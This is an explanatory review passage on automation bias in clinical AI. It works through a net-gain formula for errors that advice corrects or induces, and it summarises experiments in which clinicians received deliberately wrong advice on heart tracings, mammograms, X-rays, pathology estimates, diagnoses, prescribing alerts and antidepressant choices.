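People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

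Experts also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers slipped mammograms into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, raising the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case as out of place. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic (30%, according to Kunar) than in a laboratory test in which cancers were common.

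These experiments tested how well people find rare targets in images, so applying the results to rare machine errors is an inference. The inference is reasonable because clinicians checking a highly accurate program also seldom find a mistake. Kunar reports some direct support for it: misplaced computer marks impaired people's searches more when targets were rare than when they were common.

If the inference is right, many experiments overstate how well clinicians catch errors. Researchers need enough errors to count, so they include far more than a clinic would see. Sossavi and colleagues used 95 cancers in 220 women, but they put the share in ordinary screening at 0.6%. They warn that so many cancers may have made the readers more vigilant, and they caution against treating the study's correction rates as estimates for a real programme.

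Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe, and suggest ways to design systems that support that vigilance. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the management professor Christopher Myers calls the demands of assistive AI "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems while caring for patients.

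If the miss rates in the search experiment applied to machine errors, clinicians would miss 35 errors in 1,000 cases from a machine that was wrong in 500 of them, 16 from one that was wrong in 100, and three from one that was wrong in ten. A more accurate machine would therefore leave fewer errors unnoticed, even though clinicians would miss a larger share of them. The limits of vigilance are a reason to expect little from the clinician's check when a machine is very accurate, but they don't justify choosing a less accurate machine.

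### Counting corrected and induced errors

Whether the tool helps on balance depends on how often the clinician follows its advice when only one of them would be right. If both would be right, or both wrong in the same way, following the advice changes nothing.

Let *r* be the uptake of right advice: among cases where the clinician alone would be wrong and the machine is right, the share that end up right. Let *w* be the uptake of wrong advice: among cases where the clinician alone would be right and the machine is wrong, the share that end up wrong. Then:

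Net gain in accuracy = *r* × P(machine right, clinician wrong) − *w* × P(machine wrong, clinician right)

P is the proportion of all cases in which the unaided clinician and the machine give that combination of answers. The first product is the share of cases in which the advice corrects an error, and the second is the share in which it causes one.

A clinician who is 80% accurate is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. If a machine is 90% accurate and its errors are independent of hers, so that it is no more likely to fail on the cases she finds hard, it is right in 180 of those 200 cases and wrong in 80 of the 800 she gets right. With *r* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.3, its advice corrects 108 of her errors and causes 24 new ones, so she ends up right in 884 cases.

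Now suppose the machine is only 60% accurate for one group of patients, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. The clinician is as accurate as before and responds to the advice in the same way.

| Per 1,000 cases | Machine 90% accurate | Machine 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine is right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the clinician is right | 80 | 320 |
| Errors corrected (*r* = 0.6) | 108 | 72 |
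| Errors induced (*w* = 0.3) | 24 | 96 |
| Clinician's accuracy unaided | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the advice | 88.4% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy if she always defers | 90% | 60% |

The same habits that helped her with most patients make her less accurate with this group, even though she resists 70% of the wrong advice that could mislead her. With these values of *r* and *w*, the advice does more harm than good when the machine's accuracy is below two-thirds. For the harm and benefit to balance in this group, she would have to reduce *w* from 0.3 to 0.225.

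If she always deferred, *r* and *w* would both be 1 and her accuracy would equal the machine's. For most patients that would be slightly better than using her judgement, because she rejects 72 right suggestions and only 56 wrong ones. In the weaker group, deferring would make her much less accurate. A rule of always deferring, or of never deferring, would therefore be wrong for one group or the other, and she may not know that the groups differ.

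The hospital may not know either. If one patient in ten belongs to the group for which the tool performs worse, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 87.3%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would judge the tool a success and miss the harm to that group.

The formula also suggests that skilled clinicians should benefit less, since they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. If the clinician is 95% accurate and everything else is as in the first group, the advice corrects 27 errors per 1,000 cases and causes 28.5 new ones, so she would do slightly better without it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though the results were inconsistent. One reason may be that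 experience also affects uptake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI.

In practice, *w* is an average over many errors, some much easier to notice than others. It should be close to zero for the ovarian cyst in a man and much higher for a plausible mass on a mammogram. An update that removed a program's most obvious errors would make it more accurate but would also raise *w*, because the remaining errors would be harder to notice.

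The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but some do more harm than others. Challen and colleagues note that dermatologists who are unsure about a mole tend to call it malignant, because a needless biopsy does less harm than a missed melanoma. A program trained only for accuracy may not do the same. A clinician who followed it could make fewer errors overall but miss more melanomas.

### When the clinician and the machine make the same mistakes

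Clinician and machine errors can overlap more than they would if they were independent, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both. With the clinician still at 80% accuracy and the machine at 90%, independent errors would make both wrong in 20 of the 1,000 cases. If both are wrong in 60 instead, the machine alone is right in 140 cases and the clinician alone in 40. The advice then corrects 84 errors and induces 12, so accuracy is 87.2%, down from 88.4% with independent errors.

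With maximum overlap, the machine fails only on cases that the clinician would also get wrong. It induces no errors but corrects only 60, and accuracy is 86%. Overlap reduces both the errors a tool induces and the errors it corrects, and it reduces corrections more as long as *r* is larger than *w*. If the clinician always defers to the machine, overlap makes no difference because her accuracy equals the machine's.

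When an AI tool fails on different cases from the clinician, it can help her more but also has more chances to mislead her. Sossavi and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. Seven of the eight cancers that the AI missed were masses. The radiologists who read first together missed 15 cancers, only seven of which were masses, and they were more prone to miss subtle asymmetries between the breasts. The exact proportions are unreliable because there were so few cancers.

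### Choosing what to compare wrong advice with

Estimating induced errors requires comparing wrong advice with no advice, but many studies compare wrong advice with right advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested an incorrect one. The 22.5-point gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. Wrong suggestions did no net harm if unaided clinicians would have scored 40% on the same cases, but they account for the whole gap if unaided clinicians would have scored 62.5%.

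The prescribing experiment had all three conditions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) first reported its results. These include some cases with interruptions that the later analysis of checking left out.

| Share of cases | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

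Compared with right alerts, wrong alerts raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous drug by 69.5 percentage points. But students without alerts prescribed it in nearly half of the cases, and wrong alerts caused an increase of 28.7 points over that level. The other 40.8 points are the benefit that right alerts would have brought. The choice of comparison matters much less for the safe drug, because students without alerts rarely withheld it, so right alerts had little to improve. Wrong alerts raised the share who withheld it by 56.9 points compared with no alerts and 59.0 points compared with right alerts.

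These figures also allow rough estimates of *r* and *w*, assuming that right alerts never made a good decision bad and wrong ones never made a bad decision good. Right alerts corrected 40.8 of the 49.1 points of unaided error, so *r* is about 0.83. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, success fell by 28.7 points from the unaided 50.9, so *w* is about 0.56. For false alarms about safe drugs, *w* was about 0.61. Both values of *w* are well above the 0.3 in the worked example, though the participants were students, most of whom rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair.

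Studies count "overturned" answers in different ways, so a reported percentage may not be *w*. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. They report that wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of 7%, and that earlier studies in other specialties found 6% to 11%. In the worked example, *w* is 30%, because the 24 induced errors are 30% of the cases in which wrong advice could have misled the clinician. The same 24 errors are 3% of the cases she had right alone and 2.4% of all cases.

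Unaided results also help estimate how accurate a tool must be to do more good than harm. In the prescribing experiment, an alert for a dangerous drug prevented errors in 40.8% of cases, and a failure to alert added errors in 28.7%. If students responded the same way regardless of the software's accuracy, software that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous drugs would reduce this kind of error. That threshold is low because the students did so badly without the software, and it doesn't account for the safe drugs that false alarms would lead them to withhold.

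## Experiments with planted errors in images and heart tracings

In a planted-error experiment, researchers take cases whose right answers they know, make some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose, and record what clinicians decide. A related design uses the mistakes a real program makes. Medical images and heart tracings suit both designs because a clinician can read the same image or tracing with and without the AI's advice.

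### Wrong readings on heart tracings

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, gave 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) 23 ECGs to read, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. When the computer was right, its interpretation raised the share of findings residents got right from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop that could be due to chance.

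The effect was much clearer in how often residents made the same mistake as the computer. Residents who saw a wrong interpretation agreed with it 67.7% of the time, while residents who had not seen it made the same mistake 34.6% of the time. So about half of the agreement would have happened without the computer. Agreement with the wrong answer rose by far more than accuracy fell, perhaps because some residents who adopted the computer's mistake would otherwise have made a different one.

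*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a smaller test, in which 105 residents at teaching conferences heard a short case, read one ECG and chose a treatment. They drew their handouts from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the rest had no interpretation. The two groups read the ECG about equally well, but 30% of the residents given the wrong interpretation recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others.

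Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% of those with the computer's interpretation wanted the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. The printout seems to have served as a second opinion that made them more willing to act on their own mistake. An experiment that scored only the residents' readings would have found no harm. A result from one tracing is weak evidence for a general rule, but most of the experiments on images don't measure treatment decisions, so they could easily miss such an effect.

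*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger test at a Czech hospital. Fifteen junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other branches of internal medicine read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no advice, and in another each ECG came with a single proposed diagnosis, half of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors did these two rounds in the reverse order, so practice can't explain the difference in results between the two rounds.

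Wrong proposals lowered accuracy below the unaided level in both groups, the same direction as the 2003 result but with far more readings. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong proposals and the other group accepted 42.3%, though with so few doctors this difference could be due to chance. Both groups accepted nearly nine in ten of the correct proposals.

Yet the doctors were more accurate overall with the single proposals than without them, even though the "computer" was no more reliable than a coin toss. They accepted most of the correct advice and rejected more than half of the wrong advice. In the formula for net gain, this difference in uptake was large enough to outweigh the tool's poor reliability.

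In the last round, each tracing came with four proposed answers, one of which was always right, and accuracy was higher still. Novotny and colleagues think the list kept the doctors from anchoring on one answer. But a real program's list would sometimes omit the right answer, and because everyone did this round last, practice may also have improved their accuracy.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

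Researchers can use software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms to study errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 film readers to decide which of 60 women needed further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had left about half of those cancers, an unusually large share, unmarked or put its marks somewhere else. Nineteen other readers judged the same films without the software.

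Readers with the software found fewer cancers than readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked. Readers without the software recalled 46% of the women with these cancers, and readers with it recalled 21%. These cancers were difficult to detect, since even the unaided readers missed more than half. The absence of marks seems to have roughly halved the women's chance of being recalled. However, the two groups consisted of different readers who were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from differences in skill.

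Later experiments support the finding. According to *The message matters*, a study of how the software's message affects searches for cancer, correct marks reduce the number of cancers people miss. But when the software leaves a cancer unmarked or marks a different area, people miss more than they would without it. Wrong marks also lead them to call back more healthy women.

Alberdi's group had designed their test to include many software failures. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), by Povyakalo, Alberdi and two colleagues, reanalyzed an earlier study with a more ordinary mix of cases, in which 50 readers had each judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. That study had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis sorted readers by how well they told cancer from healthy tissue, and cancers by how many readers had missed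 them.

An average close to zero had concealed two opposite effects of the software. For the 44 weaker readers, it raised detection of 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or less than one extra cancer found per reader. For the six strongest readers, it lowered detection of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, or about two more cancers missed per reader.

The sorting was done after the data were collected, and six readers are very few, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement. The hypothesis is plausible because the software mostly marked the easy cancers, which the best readers did not need help with, and often missed the hard ones, which those readers were the most likely to find on their own.

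### Whether experience protects

Experienced readers have done better in experiments with wrong scores and false marks. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to almost certainly cancer. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

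*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers, three at each of three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging places in an artery) in brain scans of 20 patients. They read the scans once with an AI's marks and once without. In ten of the patients, the AI had marked a spot where there was no aneurysm.

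| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Healthy brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Healthy brain scans called unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures, which Sánchez reviews, are among the most widely quoted in this field. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, makes clear that the figure of about 80% is accuracy with correct AI advice. Nobody rated the mammograms unaided, so the fall from 80%, which people often read as the damage done by the AI, probably overstates the harm. Some harm is still hard to doubt, because inexperienced radiologists given wrong advice were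 right about one time in five, roughly as often as someone guessing among the five categories, and trained readers working alone should do a good deal better.

The aneurysm study does include unaided readings, so its second pair of columns measures harm directly. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in seven with it. If the false marks never made anyone less suspicious, they changed 12 of those 19 correct judgements, or 63%. The same calculation gives 22% for the moderately experienced readers and 0% for the very experienced. Thirty readings from three people are too few to show whether experts are unaffected. Also, a reader who moved one step up the scale of suspicion might still have sent the patient home.

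The false marks in the published examples sat on harmless variants, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches from another. Experts have seen many of these variants and can identify them, which may be why the marks had no visible effect on them. An unmarked mammogram has no marked spot to identify, and the same knowledge does little to direct a reader's attention to a place the software did not mark. This difference would reconcile these results with Povyakalo's.

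Wrong advice can still mislead experts. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images that came with wrong advice right. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues had 302 clinicians diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs, first alone and then with an AI's probabilities for seven diagnoses. In one part of the study, they altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, and clinicians at every level, including experts, became less accurate than they had been alone.

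In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised a mammogram rating after seeing an AI's output. Some said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When residents kept the rating and changed only their confidence in it, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who goes back to the image to look at something she overlooked may notice that the AI's suggestion is false. If she changes her rating or her confidence because she trusts the AI, she has nothing new to check the suggestion against.

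### The same wrong advice from a person

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors respond differently to wrong advice when they are told it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine; the second group often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. For two of the eight, chosen at random, the findings and diagnosis were wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a program as accurate as specialists, and the other half read that it came from Dr S. Johnson, a radiologist with the same record.

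The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed a machine had produced it, but they followed it just as often. For a single piece of advice on a single case, this is good support for the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that a wrong colleague misleads in the same way as a wrong computer. It also suggests that surveys of clinicians' opinions of AI may not predict how they use it.

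Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38 points more accurate. The experiment had no unaided arm, so these gaps have the same weakness as the mammogram figures. The scoring also counted doctors as right if they rejected a wrong diagnosis, whatever they put in its place, so some answers scored as right may have been new mistakes.

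The study does give a good measure of how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis. Of the radiologists, who were each given two wrong diagnoses, 28% accepted both, 28% rejected both and the rest accepted one, so as a group they accepted half. The other doctors accepted 62% of the wrong diagnoses they were given.

Gaube and colleagues' data give little support for their conclusion that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice and others consistently critical of it. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both by chance and another 25% would reject both, which is close to what happened. The figures for the other doctors are also near what chance would produce (39% accepting both, against an observed 42%). Two wrong cases are too few to show whether a doctor is consistently susceptible. This may be why no trait the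 researchers measured, such as experience or attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

Wrong advice made an especially large difference on two X-rays chosen to test known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tips of the lungs. A doctor who doesn't think to look there finds nothing to contradict the advice. But the doctors felt less confident when the advice was wrong, so many who accepted it had some doubt.

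### Meeting the machine halfway

The 28 pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image. Unlike a diagnosis, which is either accepted or rejected, a percentage can be moved partway towards the AI's figure, so the study could measure how far each expert moved. The AI's errors were real rather than planted. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and miscounted substantially on the others, which included images unlike those it had been trained on.

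The analysis treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

Final estimate = (1 − *ω*) × own estimate + *ω* × AI's estimate

A weight *ω* of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its estimate. Fitting both weights to the data gave 0.55 for the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was smaller, but still above zero, when its estimate was further from the truth than the expert's.

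Moving almost halfway towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, although in other research people have typically moved only about 30% of the way. But it can lead to a wrong decision when there is a cut-off. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. Suppose the true share is 20%, the expert alone would say 20% and the AI says 40%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, she settles on 28.8%, and the specimen goes for sequencing with too few tumour cells. The test may then miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

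In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert who had been on the right side of the cut-off followed the AI to the wrong side, which gives the 7% rate of automation bias. In another 29, the AI brought an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good to the decisions that follow from the experts' percentage estimates, but the estimates themselves moved closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

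Both counts probably include some changes unrelated to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later. All of the experts also did the AI round second, after practising on the same images. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how many such changes to subtract from each count.

A ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure for half of the images in each round. Harmful switches were no more frequent with the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 readings both with and without it. However, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the harmful switches ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The difference in distance from the truth is uncertain because it is based on only 19 readings in each condition. Pathologists in a hospital are also more likely to feel pressure from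 a pile of waiting specimens than from a clock on one image.

### Right advice that readers discount

With the AI, only 67 of those 560 readings crossed the cut-off in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues remark that the experts seemed reluctant to take advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists such reluctance as a hazard alongside automation bias.

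In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so they should have gained a lot from it. The clinical history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so.

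Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers with those of an ideal reasoner who applied Bayes' rule to the same information. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own impression. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, though it came from the same image they were looking at, so they became too confident when it agreed with them. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these habits, it would usually be better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

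This finding is compatible with the experiments in which radiologists accepted half or more of the wrong advice, though the two seem to conflict. A reader who gives the AI's advice roughly the same weight every time will give it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong, so she loses part of the benefit and takes on part of the harm. Telling her to trust the AI less would reduce the harm but also the benefit.

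Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists working on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that AI help made some better and others worse. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more. The AI's inaccurate predictions, which were real errors rather than planted ones, lowered the radiologists' performance overall and on half of the individual findings.

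That result casts doubt on the assumption, encouraged by earlier studies, that less skilled clinicians gain the most from AI. In Tschandl's experiment, good AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that the least experienced gained the most. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar pattern in a test in which 41 clinicians sorted pigmented skin lesions into seven classes with and without a newer AI. Accuracy improved by 17% for the least competent clinicians, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the best. On chest X-rays, however, outward signs of skill seem to be a poor guide to who will benefit, so a hospital could not simply reserve the tool for its junior staff.

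The newer dermatology test also differs from Tschandl's in how clinicians with AI compared with the AI alone. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* cites the 2020 result that clinicians with AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the newer test, clinicians were 69% accurate without the AI and 80% accurate with it, which made them about as accurate as the AI alone, at 81%. The test reports no separate results for the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the clinicians may have corrected many of its errors and overruled about as many of its right answers.

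### From the experiment to the clinic

These experiments can show that wrong advice caused an error, which ordinary patient records cannot. They are much less able to show this when they have no comparison group of clinicians working without the AI.

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | Who read without advice |
|---|---|---|
| *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs* | The only interpretation supplied | Other residents |
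| Novotny and colleagues, single proposals | 50 of 100 tracings | The same doctors |
| Alberdi and colleagues | About half of the cancers | A different group of readers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | Nobody |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | Nobody |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | False marks in 10 of 20 patients | The same readers |
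| Rosbach and colleagues | Real errors, substantial on about half of the images | The same experts, always first |

Most tools in daily use are wrong less often than those in these experiments. An experiment can estimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice, but the number of patients affected also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If radiologists accepted half of all wrong advice, as they did with the chest X-rays, and a tool gave a wrong diagnosis in 2% of cases, they would accept ten wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 cases. They would have made some of those mistakes without the tool.

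Readers may not behave the same way in the clinic either. If the prevalence effect applies to machine errors, readers will miss them more easily in the clinic, where they are rarer. Disease is also far more common in these tests than in the clinic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how that mix, along with AI support, would affect radiologists.

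Other features of the design could instead make clinicians look more gullible than they are. Researchers pick plausible errors, whereas a real program sometimes makes mistakes that anyone would notice. Gaube's team had radiologists check that the wrong advice was believable, and supplied false findings to go with each false diagnosis. The scoring can also exaggerate the AI's influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted a resident's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But residents can make the same mistake on their own, as Tsai's did about a third of the time without having seen the computer's answer.

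The readers also worked without a patient. Novotny's doctors had only the tracings, with no history, and were not allowed to consult anyone or look anything up. A radiologist at work can compare a new scan with last year's or telephone the doctor who ordered it, and in many screening programmes a second radiologist reads the same mammogram.

Wrong answers in these experiments also had no consequences for patients or participants. The doctors in Gaube's study spent 10 to 15 minutes on a web page in return for a raffle entry, and Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their experts worked less diligently than they would have on real specimens. In practice, fear of missing a cancer might make a radiologist look harder. It might equally make her accept a false alarm she would have dismissed in an experiment, because wrongly overruling the software would have consequences for her and the patient.

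## Experiments with wrong advice on diagnosis, prescribing and treatment

Wrong advice about a diagnosis or a drug often takes more work to check than a mark on an image. Most experiments on such advice use vignettes (written patient cases). Several of these experiments also recorded what clinicians decided without advice, which Gaube's and Dratsch's experiments on images did not.

### Diagnoses gained and given up

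Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two early diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference. The user entered a patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. The 216 participants came from three US medical centres and were split equally among faculty internists, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases drawn from real patients, listing possible diagnoses before and after using one of the programs.

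In the study by Friedman and colleagues, the correct diagnosis was on the participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and in 45.4% after it, a net gain of 115 cases. It appeared only after the consultation in 232 cases and only before it in 117, so participants lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

On their own, the participants had been right in 764 cases and wrong in about 1,170, so they dropped 15% of their correct diagnoses and picked up 20% of the ones they had missed. The uptake of wrong advice, *w*, was probably higher than 15%, because in many of the 764 cases the program also suggested the right disease, which gave the participant no reason to drop it. For a similar reason, *r* was probably higher than 20%.

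Some of the 117 losses may have had little to do with wrong advice. Nobody wrote a second list without using a program, so the count includes any diagnoses that people would have dropped anyway after reconsidering the case. According to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial that compares its results with Friedman's, each list in Friedman's study could hold no more than six diseases. A doctor with a full list had to remove one to add the program's suggestion.

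The later trial also reports results for the doctors only, whose accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. By subtraction, the students' accuracy rose from about a quarter of cases to about a third. This is roughly twice the doctors' gain, as expected from the formula for net gain.

*Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* describes an experiment in which 76 people, from students to consultants, planned the care of simulated patients, then revised their plans after consulting a program called ISABEL. In 94 of 751 such episodes, they added at least one important diagnosis, and they never dropped one. But they removed important tests from their plans in 44 episodes and important treatment steps in 24, which the researchers would have missed if they had looked only at diagnoses. Some of these deletions may be ordinary second thoughts, because this experiment too had no group that revised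 its plans without the software.

### False alerts and missing alerts

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students each worked through nine vignettes: three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. Each set of three contained a simple case, a simple case with an interruption, and a complex case. The interruption came while the student was reading about a drug, and required them to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose before continuing. Each case with wrong alerts contained both a missing alert and a false one.

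| Share of students who made the error | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, simple case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, interrupted case | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, complex case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld the safe drug, simple case | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Withheld the safe drug, interrupted case | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
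| Withheld the safe drug, complex case | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

A clinical pharmacist rated the danger from the unflagged drug as potentially lethal in one of the nine vignettes, serious in five and significant in three.

The false alerts increased errors more than the missing ones did, which is surprising because they were easier to check. A false alert named the drug and, in this system, linked directly to the reference entry that would have shown the alert was wrong, whereas a missing alert left the student to suspect one drug among several. The researchers had also told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them and follow the reference if it disagreed. Perhaps withholding a drug felt like the cautious choice, even though it left the patient without a safe and necessary medicine.

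When students overrode a false alert, they often typed that there was no true contraindication, and many cited the drug reference. Those who overrode a correct alert often wrote that the patient usually took this dose, or named the condition the drug was meant to treat. These students had weighed the alert against something they knew about the patient, and made a prescribing error as a result.

Neither complexity nor interruptions clearly changed the effect of wrong alerts, but the experiment seems to have been a poor test of complexity. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug almost as often in the simple cases as in the complex ones (first column of the table), so the extra information had barely made the task harder. The interruptions may also have been too mild. The half-finished prescription stayed on the screen to remind students where they had stopped, whereas a junior doctor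 called away to another patient may not return to the prescription for an hour.

### Advice on which antidepressant to choose

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Of these, 195 were psychiatrists, and half of the 220 had prescribed antidepressants for ten years or more. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 scenarios, which were built from five vignettes and shown in random order. Five scenarios came without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with a wrong one.

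A depressed patient often has several reasonable options, so five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A wrong recommendation was a drug rated 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had affected the heart.

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. The drop of 0.058 with wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain of 0.027 with right advice could be due to chance. The system was right 67% of the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the average score over all the scenarios with advice was 0.356. If both differences are real, such a system would have to be right about 68% of the time for clinicians to score as well on average with its advice as without it.

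Clinicians who had always taken the first recommendation would have scored 0.667. A clinician who picked a fair drug every time would score only 0.5, and the standard is the opinion of five experts, so the clinicians' own scores do not show that two in three of their choices were bad medicine. A low score here is weaker evidence of harm than a dangerous prescription in Lyell's experiment.

The design probably also limited how far clinicians relied on the advice. Each recommendation carried a different model's name, to stop clinicians from forming a view of any one model's accuracy. The screen also listed the top five drugs, and when the advice was wrong, only the first was a bad choice. A clinician who rejected it could still take good advice from the rest of the list.

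Some recommendations came with an explanation. The average score was lowest, at 0.262, when wrong recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly shaped the prediction. This was the only version that scored significantly below the unaided level when the researchers tested each one separately. However, the scores for the different kinds of explanation were too close to show that this one did more harm than the others, or than no explanation.

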